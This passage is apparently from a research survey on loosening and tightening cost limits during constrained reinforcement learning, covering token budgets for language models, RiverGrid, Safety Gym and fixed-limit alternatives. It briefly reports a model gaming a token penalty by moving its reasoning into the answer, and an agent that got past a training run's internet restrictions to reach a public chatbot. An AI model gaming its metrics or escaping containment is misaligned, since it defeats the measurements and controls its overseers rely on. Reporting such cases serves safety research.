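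The shape of the length reward may explain part of this. At a target of 87, any response longer than 174 tokens earns no length reward, so shortening a response from 256 tokens to 200 gains nothing. After a smaller drop, a response that matched the old target still earns 57% of the length reward, and removing each further token increases it. On GSM8K, the model with the single drop finished at 178 tokens, just above the 174-token cutoff. The fixed-target model reached 87 tokens from similarly long responses, but it had twice as many steps at that target.

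Hammoud and colleagues also found that lowering the target in equal steps gave higher average accuracy than the exponential schedule (60.0% versus 57.9%). When they made the length reward flat for all responses up to the target, accuracy fell to 55.0% and length to 94 tokens. The flat version is closer to an ordinary cost limit, which doesn't reward an agent for using up its budget.

### Fixed limits that also work

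A strict limit can stay fixed throughout training if the training algorithm handles failed attempts well. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, whose responses normally average 7,747 tokens, with a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens from the first step. Responses that reached the limit received no reward. Early in training, nearly half of the problems produced no reward in any of 16 attempts, and accuracy fell steadily under GRPO, a standard algorithm.

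They then made three changes to the algorithm. They rescaled rewards across the whole batch instead of within each problem's group, which made the updates less noisy. They allowed larger increases in the probability of rare words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. They also replaced problems on which all 16 attempts failed or all succeeded. The resulting model averaged 2,405 tokens, 69% fewer than before, and was slightly more accurate on all five test sets. With these changes, more elaborate length penalties only traded accuracy against length.

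The third change works like a curriculum in which the problems get harder while the limit stays fixed at 4,000 tokens. As the model learns to be brief, it begins to solve harder problems within that limit, and those problems enter its training.

This doesn't contradict the failures that Tzannetos and colleagues observed. A limit of 4,000 tokens is about half of the model's usual response length, whereas their limits were between 10% and 35%. Liu, Dong and colleagues' model could learn from about half of the problems from the start, and discarding hopeless problems helps only if there are others left to learn from.

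Fixed limits have also worked in other settings. *LACONIC* (2026) limits the average length of responses and penalizes tokens with a Lagrange multiplier, much as PPO-Lagrangian penalizes cost. With fixed budgets from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, average length quickly fell below the budget and then stayed near it. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) gives a model several problems to solve within one fixed budget, such as three problems in 5,120 tokens, and reports much better results than explicit length penalties.

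However, the effects of a fixed limit can persist after the limit is raised. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with a cap of about 4,000 tokens and tested it on AIME, a mathematics competition. The untrained model exceeded that cap on every problem. Training raised accuracy at the cap by 34.8 percentage points. But when both models could use about 64,000 tokens, the trained one was 30.2 points less accurate than the untrained one. It still averaged only about 5,000 tokens, and forcing it to reason for longer didn't restore its accuracy. Zavidnyi and colleagues didn't test whether a gradually tightened cap would have the same effect.

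In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) report the clearest result against annealing. They gave each problem its own token budget, which started at the median length of the model's correct answers and fell towards the earliest point at which the model could answer correctly if forced to stop. They compared this with a plain length penalty on AMC, another mathematics competition.

| Training method | Accuracy | Average reasoning tokens |
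|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 6,280 |
| Plain length penalty | 80.3% | 5,911 |
| Annealed budget, best version | 83.0% | 5,996 |
| Annealed budget, full training set | 79.2% | 6,264 |

Annealing saved no more tokens than the penalty, and the accuracy differences were within the sampling error of about 4 points. Jayabahu and Adeleke conclude that a single reward for a whole response can only shorten the longest responses, since it doesn't indicate where the model should stop. That conclusion looks too broad, because Liu, Dong and colleagues used such a reward on what appears to be the same model and cut its average response length on AMC by two thirds. Annealing also had little room to help in this experiment, because the model already solved most problems and correct answers always received a higher reward than wrong ones.

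These results suggest that a gradual start matters most when almost no attempts succeed under the final target. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) found the same pattern with a curriculum that made problems deeper instead of limits tighter. At moderate depths, models learned the task with or without the curriculum, but needed less computing power with it. At the greatest depth, accuracy stalled at about 45% without the curriculum and reached 98% with it.

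### From token limits to safety limits

During training, going over a token limit only wastes computing power, so a developer can loosen the limit freely, whereas an unsafe action may hurt someone. In their closest test to a safety limit, Tzannetos and colleagues used a grid world with lava squares that the finished agent must never touch. Their curriculum worked better than training under that limit from the start, but they measured success under the final limit, not how often the agents touched lava during training.

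Language models also start with more skill than a robot that begins with random movements. Qwen could solve 77% of SVAMP problems before this training and only had to learn to be brief, while the robot has to learn the task itself during the loose stage. The token experiments are therefore better evidence for tightening a limit gradually on a capable agent than for using a loose limit to teach a beginner.

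The kind of limit matters too. In Tzannetos and colleagues' table, the total failures occurred when each response had its own limit and exceeding it removed all reward. The nearest equivalent in robotics, the strictest version of CaT, also learned nothing. *LACONIC* limits an average, which is more like PPO-Lagrangian, and its fixed budgets caused no comparable failure.

Harm is also harder to measure than length. Even token counts can be gamed. When *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) penalised only the tokens in a model's reasoning section, the model learned to end that section early and continue reasoning in its final answer. Counting tokens across the whole response fixed the problem, but harm can't be counted exactly like this.

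Developers train language models under limits on harm. *Safe RLHF* (2023) scores each response with two learned models, one for helpfulness and one for harmfulness. It then maximises helpfulness while a Lagrange multiplier sets the penalty for harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes this limit as a requirement that average harmfulness stay at or below a preset threshold. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that this approach does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets the threshold.

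*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) starts with a limit on the harmfulness of each response, then relaxes it to a limit of 0 on the average. Harmfulness scores can be negative, so nine harmless responses at −1 each and one very harmful response at +9 meet the limit exactly. This makes a threshold of 0 much looser here than d = 0 is in Safety Gym, and it allows the multiplier to fall.

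No published study appears to have started with a loose harmfulness limit and tightened it while training a language model. Later work such as *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a threshold that the user chooses, and the successors to Safe RLHF that *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reviews mainly change the type of guarantee or the training method. Gradual tightening might help if a strict limit led a model to refuse most requests, much as an agent might stand still to avoid breaking a limit. A test would have to compare gradual tightening with a fixed threshold at the same final level of harm, and count the harmful responses that the looser limit allows during training.

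## What can go wrong when the limit is loosened?

An agent trained with an annealed limit may still break the deployment limit when training ends, and it may cause more harm during training than it would under a strict limit. The extra harm matters only if violations during training have real consequences, and advocates of annealing usually assume they don't.

### Agents that never come back to the limit

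Shperberg and colleagues built a second RiverGrid map on which annealing the limit did worse than keeping it fixed. The agent may step on only one river tile, and a dry path leads around the water to the goal. They trained CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on this map with the linear, cosine and exponential schedules, and all six combinations ended with a policy that broke the limit. When the same two algorithms trained under the deployment limit from the start, both found the dry path.

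On the earlier map, the agent had to cross at least five river tiles to reach the goal, so practice in the water was useful. On this map, the best policy goes around the river, so a loose limit lets the agent practise a route it will later have to give up.

Shperberg and colleagues don't trace how the agents got stuck, but the way these algorithms learn suggests an explanation. Under a loose limit, wading across is presumably the quickest way to the goal, and because later rewards count for less, it also brings the most reward. Training therefore makes the agent wade more often, until it hardly does anything else. Suppose the dry path requires three turns, each of which the trained agent makes only 1% of the time. It takes that path about once in a million episodes, so a batch of 30 episodes will almost never contain an example to learn from. An agent at the start of training that makes each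 turn a third of the time takes the path about once in 27 episodes.

A higher penalty on cost doesn't necessarily bring the agent back under the limit. Raising the penalty λ gives reward less and less weight relative to cost, but even an algorithm that minimizes only cost can settle at a local minimum above the limit, where no small change to the policy makes it safer. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) prove that a Lagrangian method like PPO-Lagrangian ends at a policy within the limit if every local minimum of cost is within the limit. They call this condition the minimal requirement for such a guarantee.

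For example, suppose the agent's usual route costs 3 time steps in the river. If it turns aside without knowing the rest of the dry path, it wanders into a wider stretch of water and spends 5 steps there. An agent that turns aside with probability q then has an average cost of:

3(1 − q) + 5q = 3 + 2q

Cost rises with q, the probability of turning aside, so the algorithm lowers q to zero and the agent keeps wading at three times the limit. If the agent knew the rest of the dry path, turning aside would incur no cost. Its average cost would then be 3(1 − q), so the same algorithm would raise q and steer the agent out of the river.

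The agent could also meet the limit by stopping on the bank, but small changes hardly help here either. If it stands at the water's edge with 20 time steps left and enters the water with probability p at each one, cutting p from 99% to 50% still leaves it almost certain to enter the river. It would have to cut p to about 3.4% to stay dry in half of its episodes.

A heavy penalty may not reduce cost. Tessler and colleagues trained simulated robots to keep their average motor torque below 25%. A humanoid robot with no penalty used 28.6% and earned a reward of 617, while one with a fixed penalty coefficient of 100 used 30.5% and earned 119. The researchers' method, which adjusted the penalty during training, brought torque down to 24.3% with a reward of 606. These robots trained from scratch, so the heavy penalty didn't fail because of a habit learned under a loose limit.

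*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a more hopeful result for a method that builds on the safe policy-gradient steps of Mestres and colleagues. If the first policy is unsafe, the violation shrinks with high probability to a small level, which depends on the bias of the agent's estimates and on how many episodes it runs per update. However, a guarantee of this kind has to assume that the agent never meets a trap, meaning a policy above the limit where no small change lowers cost, because the gradient of cost gives no direction to move in there. This assumption is hard to check for a neural network.

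Shperberg and colleagues' remedy is the dynamic version of CLiC, which waits and adds noise. With it, both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian found the dry path on the one-tile map. In the three-turn example, if noise raised the chance of each turn from 1% to 20%, the agent would follow the whole path once in 125 episodes instead of once in a million.

As in Safety Gym, the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Waiting alone seems unlikely to have been enough, though, because an agent that has settled into wading tries other routes less and less. Noise also makes the agent move more erratically near hazards, so the remedy is suitable only where violations are tolerable.

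In Safety Gym, plain CPO broke the limit by about as much as its annealed versions did, so the loose start doesn't appear to be the cause. The annealed versions of PPO-Lagrangian met the limit there, so agents can often learn to meet a strict limit after a loose start. They probably became safer mostly while the limit was still falling, because the final 500,000 steps, after it stopped falling, allowed only about 17 updates at 30,000 steps each.

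### How much harm a schedule permits

A designer who cares about harm during training needs an estimate of the total before training starts. Shperberg and colleagues derive one for CPO from a result by Achiam and colleagues, who bound the cost of the policy that a single update produces:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2ε) γ M_C / (1 − γ)²

M_C is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state, and ε is again the size of the trust region. The new policy can overshoot the limit by at most the second term.

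Under a schedule, the limit in episode b is L_b instead of d. Adding up the bound over B episodes gives:

total cost ≤ (L_1 + L_2 + … + L_B) + (sum of the overshoots)

A linear schedule falls in equal steps from D to d, so its average limit is (D + d)/2 and the limits add up to B(D + d)/2. With 10,000 episodes and a limit that falls from 100 to 25, this is 10,000 × 62.5, or 625,000 units of cost. A constant limit of 25 permits 250,000. The same calculation works for the other fixed schedules:

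| Training limit | Average limit | Cost permitted over 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 25 | 25 | 250,000 |
| Exponential, 100 to 25 | 56.4 | 564,000 |
| Linear, 100 to 25 | 62.5 | 625,000 |
| Cosine, 100 to 25 | 72.7 | 727,000 |

The linear schedule permits 2.5 times as much cost as the constant limit. To keep the total permitted cost at 250,000, the designer would have to complete the schedule in 4,000 episodes instead of 10,000.

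Only 375,000 of the 625,000 lies above the deployment limit, and the rest would be acceptable even in deployment. Ray and colleagues argue for counting the full 625,000 when comparing training runs, because equal total costs typically mean equal risk.

Designers can also use the formula to choose a starting limit. If they can accept a total of 400,000 over 10,000 episodes, the linear schedule can start no higher than 2 × 400,000/10,000 − 25 = 55. If they can accept only 250,000, they cannot loosen the limit at all.

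None of these figures include overshoots. In theory, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, a single update can overshoot by up to 1,400 times M_C, though this bound, like the one for ACPO, is usually too loose to rule anything out. The 625,000 is therefore an estimate for an agent that keeps to its limits, not a guaranteed maximum.

The bound also assumes that CPO solves its update problem exactly, with accurate advantages, but in practice CPO estimates the advantages from samples. The bound doesn't apply to recovery steps, which become more likely if the limit falls faster than the agent can reduce its costs.

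Discounting weakens the guarantee further. At γ = 0.99, an unsafe step halfway through a 1,000-step episode adds only 0.007 to the discounted total, so the actual number of unsafe steps could far exceed that total. The calculation doesn't cover PPO-Lagrangian, which has no comparable bound on a single update.

The dynamic version of CLiC can start with an infinite limit. The sum of its limits is then infinite too, and only the environment caps the harm. In Safety Gym, that cap is 1,000 per episode, or 10 million over 10,000 episodes. If CLiC starts at 100 instead, the limits allow at most 1 million over the same number of episodes, because the limit never rises. The designer can't calculate a tighter figure beforehand, because the limit depends on how the agent learns.

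### Do violations in training matter?

Ignoring violations during training is easiest to justify in a simulator. Tangri and Calliess (2026) point out in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* that an agent can try unsafe policies in a simulator at no real risk, but an agent exploring the real world has to enter harmful states to learn to avoid them. Simulated practice is also often far cheaper and faster. On this view, a strict training limit in a simulator protects nobody and may leave the agent with a worse policy.

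Shperberg and colleagues extend the argument to safe practice in the real world, such as rescue workers training in warmer water. Their formal model assumes that training and deployment differ only in the cost limit, but in this example the water temperature differs too. Warmer water makes practice safer, but the workers don't learn how cold affects their hands. Simulators have the same weakness. Mistakes in a simulator do no real harm, but its differences from the real world can mislead the agent.

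In *SPiDR*, As, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained policies entirely in simulation, then tested them on a physical remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. They ran each policy five times on the car or ten times on the Go1. Policies trained with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physical properties during training, met the cost limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both machines.

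As and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the real cost can exceed the simulated one:

real cost ≤ simulated cost + γL_C/(1 − γ) × (average simulator error)

The error is the distance between the simulator's predicted next state and the real one, and L_C measures how sharply future cost changes with the state. At γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 99 × L_C, so even a small error can allow a large increase in cost. If L_C is 1 and the average error is 0.1, a policy with a simulated cost of 25 could have a real cost of up to 34.9. An agent that finishes training right at the deployment limit could therefore exceed it once deployed.

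Their own method, SPiDR, adds a cost wherever different versions of the simulator predict different next states. Its policies met the limit on both machines. On the car, they also performed better than the domain-randomised policies, which often overshot the target.

In As and colleagues' example with a four-legged robot, the simulators disagreed most when the robot stumbled or flipped over. This could be a problem for annealing, because an agent under a loose limit probably spends more time in such situations, where the simulator is least reliable. It could learn a fast manoeuvre that works only because of the simulator's errors, and keep part of it as the limit tightens. They didn't test annealing, so how often this happens is unknown.

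Some tasks have no adequate simulator, so the agent may have to learn in the real world. Ray and colleagues give the example of a recommender system, which should not expose users to psychologically harmful material. If such a system learns from real users, a loose limit lets it harm them during training. But Tangri and Calliess write that in high-stakes settings, training still rarely happens where the agent will work.

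Designers can't assume that a training environment is sealed off from real systems. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The incident wasn't a test of annealing.

### When loosening is defensible

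Loosening the limit is worthwhile only if a strict limit holds the agent back. On the one-tile map, the strict limit didn't hold the agent back, and starting with a loose one made the result worse. A designer can check for this by first training an agent under the deployment limit, then comparing it, at the same final cost, with an agent whose limit started loose and was gradually tightened. In a simulator, this takes only extra computing time.

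The harm during training also has to be acceptable. In simulated training, the agent must not be able to affect anything outside the simulator, and the designer should test and monitor this. In a real practice setting, the starting limit must be finite, and the people at risk must be able to accept the total harm the schedule permits, plus an allowance for overshoots. If the deployment limit must hold from the first real episode, only simulated training can use a looser limit.

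The agent then needs enough training time at the deployment limit to settle. The designer needs to measure its cost over fresh episodes and reject any policy that exceeds the limit. If training took place in a simulator, the schedule should end below the real limit to leave room for simulator error. For example, if the real limit is 25 and the expected error is up to 10, the simulated limit should end at 15.

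The designer's estimate of that error may be wrong, so the policy also needs a check against the real system. Running it there would expose people to a policy that may be unsafe. Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, avoids this by using only episodes from a baseline policy already known to be safe.

Dejavu estimates the new policy's cost by reweighting the baseline's episodes. If the new policy is twice as likely as the baseline to take a recorded action, the cost at that step and every later one counts double, and these ratios multiply over the episode. Dejavu collects episodes until they show with high confidence that the new policy's average cost is within the limit. If a set amount of data isn't enough to show this, Dejavu rejects the policy. A poor simulator can make the test need more data, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

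A designer who tests many policies will eventually approve an unsafe one by chance if each test has the same probability of error. Dejavu therefore divides a fixed total probability of error among all its tests, however many there are. In Tangri and Calliess's experiments, the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy was at most 10%, including the chance that the first baseline was unsafe.

Dejavu was evaluated on three tasks with 20 training runs each, using simulators deliberately set up to make conditions look better than they were. It kept to its guarantee on all three and earned more reward than the other safe methods, including SPiDR. CPO, which trained directly in the target environment, earned the most but often deployed policies that broke the limit. The target environments were also simulations, so the results don't show how well the test works on physical machines.

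Tangri and Calliess didn't anneal the limit, but their test works no matter how the designer trained the new policy. It requires the new policy to behave fairly similarly to the baseline, and it assumes that episodes are independent and conditions don't change. If the only known safe policy for Point is to stand still, its recorded episodes contain no driving, so they can't show whether a policy that drives is safe.

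## Can an agent explore well without loosening the limit?

Designers who can't accept extra violations during training can keep the limit fixed and instead change how the algorithm weighs cost, which policy the agent starts from, which tasks it practises on, or what information it has about danger. Some of these changes mainly prevent harm during training, and others mainly help the agent earn more reward. Most of them require something in advance that annealing doesn't.

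### A price that reacts in time

Stooke and colleagues' remedy for the lag in PPO-Lagrangian's penalty weight λ is known as PID control, after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I S + K_D r)

Here e is the current excess cost, J_C − d. S is the running sum of past excesses, kept at or above zero, and r is the rise in cost since the last batch, or zero if cost fell. The designer chooses the three constants. With only the middle term, the formula is essentially PPO-Lagrangian's usual rule.

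Suppose d = 25, K_I = 0.001 and the other two constants are 0.01. If cost stays at 60 for ten batches, S reaches 350, so the usual rule gives λ = 0.35 and PID gives 0.70. If cost then drops to 20, the usual rule's λ falls only to 0.345, while PID's falls to about 0.30. PID can also act before the agent breaks the limit. If cost jumps from 15 to 24 while S is zero, PID raises λ to 0.08.

This makes the swings smaller, but it doesn't give an unskilled agent more practice. The Point robot that never improves would still drive clumsily in about 25 of every 60 rounds, but in shorter bursts.

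PID's results vary widely depending on who ran the test. *CSPO* uses it as one of its baselines, and Sootla and colleagues used it as the baseline for Simmer. The table shows returns at a cost limit of 25, with final costs in brackets.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, in *CSPO* | PID, in *CSPO* | PID, in Sootla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 26.2 (25.6) |
| CarGoal | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) | 27.5 (22.7) |
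| PointButton | 9.1 (24.1) | 1.4 (24.0) | 10.5 (24.0) |
| CarButton | 0.5 (25.8) | −1.4 (32.7) | 1.1 (25.0) |

Sootla and colleagues trained for more than three times as long, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. They also chose the constants for their own tests. In *CSPO*, PID did much better than PPO-Lagrangian on two tasks with a speed limit, scoring 2,798 against 1,841 on HalfCheetah and 1,579 against 607 on Hopper. PID probably needs different constants for navigation than for running robots, which would give the designer more to tune. When PID works, it keeps the agent at the limit during training, as in most of Sootla and colleagues' tests.

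CSPO's correction for policies over the limit is a second penalty, added to the usual λ:

effective λ = λ + α × max(0, J_C − d) / ‖∇J_C‖²

The length of the cost gradient, ‖∇J_C‖, measures how steeply cost changes with the network's weights. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the share of the excess that the correction is meant to remove.

The formula is derived from the smallest change in the weights that would bring the policy back to the limit. Where cost changes steeply with the weights, a tiny change is enough and a large one would overshoot. Suppose the excess is 10 and α is 0.3, so the correction is meant to remove 3 units of cost. The extra penalty is 0.3 × 10/2², or 0.75, if the steepness is 2, and 0.0075 if the steepness is 20. An ordinary multiplier would apply the same penalty in both cases.

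The correction vanishes inside the limit, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal. An agent standing on the riverbank in RiverGrid has no cost, so it gets no correction, and CSPO treats it exactly as PPO-Lagrangian does.

CSPO's largest gain over PPO-Lagrangian was on Hopper, where it earned a return of 1,692 at a cost of 7.1, compared with PPO-Lagrangian's 607 at 22.6. PPO-Lagrangian's results there varied widely, by about 475 either way. *CSPO* also measures how long the policy takes to return to the limit after breaking it. On HalfCheetah, recovery took 4.2 epochs on average where cost was flat and 7.5 where it was steep, and the agent lost essentially no return while recovering.

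The paper counts how often agents break the limit only after the first 30% of training, so these figures leave out the early period, when inexperienced agents do much of their harm.

CSPO needs no safe policy or simulator in advance, only a value for α. The experiments used 0.85 for running robots, whose violations tend to be sudden and large, and 0.3 for navigation. An automatic version sets α to the excess cost divided by the limit d, up to a maximum of 1. With d = 25, a cost of 30 gives 0.2 and a cost of 50 or more gives 1. According to the paper, the correction works less well when estimates of the cost gradient are noisy, which can happen when costs are sparse. A very strict limit makes noisy estimates more likely, because an agent that rarely touches a hazard collects few examples of what leads to one.

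### A guide that is already safe

The theory of safe learning usually assumes that the designer can supply a safe policy, but seldom includes a way to obtain one. *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) presents SaGui, a method for training one that uses two agents, a guide and a student. The guide learns to move about safely in a simulator or laboratory, where violations do no real harm. The student then learns the target task in the real world, under the real limit, with the guide's help.

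The guide is trained without the task's reward, so a designer can train it before knowing the task. It earns reward for the distance it moves at each step, subject to the cost limit, so standing still is safe but earns no reward. Guides that were only encouraged to act randomly were also safe, but they explored much less of the map and their students took longer to learn.

The student benefits from the guide in two ways, the first of which is imitation. The student gets a bonus for actions that the guide would be likely to take, weighted by the Lagrange multiplier on cost. While the student is unsafe, the multiplier is high and the student has a strong incentive to copy the guide. As the student becomes safe, the multiplier falls and the task's own reward has more influence. In PPO-Lagrangian, a rising multiplier can push an agent early in training towards doing nothing, but here it also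 pushes the agent towards a safe policy that keeps it moving.

The other is rescue, in which the student controls the robot from the start of each episode until its first unsafe step, and the guide then takes over until the end. A beginner with an independent 6% chance of touching a hazard at each step would keep control for an average of about 17 steps of a 1,000-step episode. Once its risk fell to 0.1%, it would keep control for about 630. The student's share of the practice therefore grows with its skill, without any change to the limit. Rescue can't enforce a rule such as "never touch a hazard", because the guide acts only after the student has touched one.

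Yang and colleagues tested six methods in three environments built with Safety Gym, with ten runs each. In the hardest, a Point robot had to find its goal among eight hazards and a vase, all in random positions. SaGui with the rescue rule was the only method that stayed within the limit throughout training. CPO and SAC-Lagrangian, which combines a Lagrange multiplier with an algorithm that reuses stored experience, broke the limit early in training. In the hardest environment, neither became safe.

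A version that handed control from guide to student on a fixed timetable did worse, and it failed to keep the robot safe in the two harder environments. This is a small piece of evidence for letting the agent's own behaviour set the pace, as the dynamic version of CLiC does.

Safe training beforehand didn't help much by itself. CPO and SAC-Lagrangian were no safer when they started from policies trained on the guide's reward than when they started from scratch, and sometimes they did worse. Yang and colleagues suspect that a network trained for one reward adapts poorly to another. The student also needed to act for itself during training. When the guide controlled every episode, training was safe, but the student never learned a policy that was both safe and good at the task.

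SaGui clearly lowers harm where the student trains, and a good guide speeds up learning. But the evaluation leaves out the guide's own violations, so total harm is lower only if the guide's accidents don't matter. Annealing requires the same condition. Unlike an annealed run, which produces one policy for one task, a guide can help many students with different tasks.

The method also assumes that any policy that is safe in the guide's environment is safe in the student's. This assumption can easily fail. The policies for the race car and the walking robot met the limit in simulation but exceeded it on the real machines.

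### Safer tasks first

A designer can also leave the limit and the algorithm unchanged and choose safer tasks for the agent to practise on. A learner driver, for example, might start on a road with no cars or pedestrians. In *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025) automate this choice with a method called Safe Curriculum Generation (SCG). SCG never intervenes during an episode, unlike Turchetta and colleagues' teacher. That teacher learns when to intervene by training one student after another.

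RiverGrid, with five river tiles to cross and a limit of 5, shows why easier tasks could replace a looser limit. Suppose the designer places the agent in the river, n tiles from the far bank. If it takes the right action with probability p, the crossing costs n/p on average, so the accuracy it needs depends on n:

| Tiles left to cross | Accuracy needed to stay within a limit of 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
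| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 100% |

An agent early in training can stay within the cost limit on the one-tile task and still reach the goal often enough to learn from it. Each added tile requires slightly more accuracy.

Easy tasks aren't always safe, though. Koprulu and colleagues built a maze in which the agent starts at the bottom left, the final goals lie along the top, and a hazardous area lies between them. CURROT, an earlier method for generating curricula, starts with goals near the agent and shifts them directly towards the top, through the hazards. The agent then either learns to drive through the hazards or avoids them and fails to reach the goals. SCG instead moves the goals along a hazard-free column on the right.

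SCG works in three phases:

1. It favours tasks on which the agent's cost is no higher than the median of recent successful tasks. This continues until the median falls to a set tolerance.
2. It then favours tasks on which the agent earns more than the median reward, until the median reaches a set target.
3. Finally, it moves the tasks towards the ones the agent must eventually do, keeping to tasks that the agent should manage both safely and well.

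All the experiments used PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of zero, so λ could never fall. SCG probably succeeds partly because early practice on safe tasks keeps λ low until the agent has some skill.

Besides the maze, Koprulu and colleagues used two Safety Gymnasium tasks, one in which a car has to reach a goal and one in which it has to push a box to a goal. Runs lasted between 1.5 million and 3 million steps, with ten seeds in the maze and five in each car task. SCG finished with zero cost and the highest median success rate on all three tasks. It also had the fewest violations during training of any method that achieved this. CURROT reached the same final result in the maze, with 100% success, but had many more violations during training, and it did worse than SCG on the two car tasks.

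Agents that trained on the final tasks from the start did not reliably learn good policies. In the maze, they had among the fewest violations, probably because many learned to avoid the hazards and never reached the goal. On the other tasks, they had among the most violations. A limit of zero thus caused both of the usual problems, making some agents too cautious and failing to restrain others.

Koprulu and colleagues tested which phases of SCG matter by removing the first, the second, or both on the box-pushing task. Without the first phase, several runs ended with unsafe policies. With both removed, agents had the most violations during training and lower success than the other versions. Removing only the second phase did little harm apart from reducing speed.

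This is good evidence that an agent can do less harm and perform better without a looser limit. But safety isn't guaranteed, and agents did break the zero limit during training. The violation count also covers only the tasks the agent practised. SCG's agents took longer than others to become safe on the final tasks, but by design they rarely faced those tasks before they were ready.

SCG depends on the designer's control over the environment. The designer has to be able to move the goal, and the search for safe tasks takes longer if the first ones aren't reasonably safe. This control is easy to get in a simulator or a warehouse but much harder on a public road.

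### A critic that expects the worst

An agent could explore more freely if it knew which actions were dangerous. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a second network, called a safety critic, to estimate the probability that an action will lead to a catastrophic failure. The critic needs only a signal that the agent has failed, after which the episode ends.

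The critic is conservative because its training pushes its estimates up for actions that the current policy would take and down for actions in the stored data. Unfamiliar actions therefore look more dangerous than familiar ones. Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and executes it only if the critic's estimate is at most:

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − F)

χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode, and F is the share of episodes that ended in failure in the previous round. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and F = 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If F rises above χ, the threshold becomes negative and no action can pass. In practice, the agent draws up to 100 actions, and if none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. It therefore becomes more cautious after a bad round without any change in χ.

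The tests covered five simulated tasks with four seeds each. In two, a robot crosses a maze and dies once it has spent 25 steps in traps. Each episode therefore has a limit of 25 trap steps, which a share χ of episodes is allowed to break. In two others, a robot arm pushes a block that must not topple or leave a marked area. In the last, a four-legged robot must walk without falling.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues report that, at χ = 0.03, their agents had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods. They earned task rewards similar to or higher than those of the other methods, including one with no limit. CPO's failures also fell close to zero eventually, but the agents with a safety critic got there much earlier, so the method's main benefit is less harm during training.

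A stricter limit still slows learning with this method. When the researchers lowered χ, failures became rarer but rewards rose more slowly. Even at χ = 0, the agent failed quite a few times before the rate dropped, after about 500 episodes. An agent that learns about danger only by failing has to fail a few times, because even a pessimistic critic can't detect danger until it has been trained. The researchers add that on tasks where stability itself is hard to learn, the method would fail without further assumptions. The walking robots needed such help, so they started with a controller that could already stand.

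### Expanding what the agent knows to be safe

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) avoids the early failures by starting from policies already known to be safe. The algorithm learns a model of how the robot moves and tracks where the model is uncertain. It accepts a new policy only if its cost would stay within the limit even under the least favourable model that fits the data.

In the first of two training stages, the agent ignores the task and runs whichever accepted policy would take it where the model is most uncertain. As with OptPess-LP, more policies qualify as the data accumulate. After a set number of episodes, the agent switches to earning reward within the enlarged set of policies.

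The first stage matters because the best policy may lie outside the set of policies that the agent initially knows to be safe. Suppose the only policy known to be safe is to stand still. An agent that looks only for reward could settle for the best policy near that one, because it would have no reason to gather data about the rest of the floor. As and colleagues similarly criticize safety filters, which replace unsafe actions just before the agent executes them. These filters keep the agent safe but can leave it exploring very badly.

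Under their assumptions, the algorithm is safe throughout training with high probability and finds a nearly optimal policy in a finite number of episodes. The proof moves outwards in very small steps, however. To accept a new policy, it adds a measure of the distance between that policy and one it already trusts to the trusted policy's worst-case cost. The total must not exceed d. When the two policies' actions differ by a small amount δ at every step, the largest part of that distance is:

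T² × C_max × (L_f/σ) × δ

T is the number of steps per episode, and C_max is the highest cost of a single step. L_f measures how sharply the robot's next state depends on its current state and action, and σ is the amount of random noise in its movements. For Point, T is 1,000 and C_max is 1. If L_f and σ are equal, the distance is about 1,000,000 × δ. In that case, with a limit of 25, a policy that starts by standing still at no cost can change its actions by at most 0.000025 in one expansion.

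That pace is impractical for training a robot. The guarantee applies to an idealised version of the algorithm, and As and colleagues built a practical variant that learns a model of the environment with modern methods. They report that it explored well on hard tasks, including Safety Gym tasks in which the agent sees only camera images, and broke the limit significantly less often. The method aims to both reduce harm and reach better policies, but it needs the most in advance. The designer has to supply safe starting policies, perhaps from a simulator or demonstrations, and the proof also requires bounds on how abruptly costs and movements can change.

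Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization penalises a policy before its cost reaches the limit, much as a barrier method does, and adds an intrinsic reward for exploring near the limit. The early penalty is meant to prevent violations, and the intrinsic reward is meant to keep that penalty from making the agent too cautious. This could help an agent that already operates close to its limit. It would do less for an agent that stands still at a cost of 0 under a limit of 25, because that agent is far from the limit.

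### Combining a fixed-limit method with annealing

No one has yet shown whether any of these methods beats annealing. *CSPO*, Koprulu et al., Yang et al. and Bharadhwaj et al. do not compare their methods with annealed limits. The closest evidence comes from Ma et al., who tested a barrier method on a walking robot and found that it earned almost the same return with a preset schedule of limits as with fixed ones.

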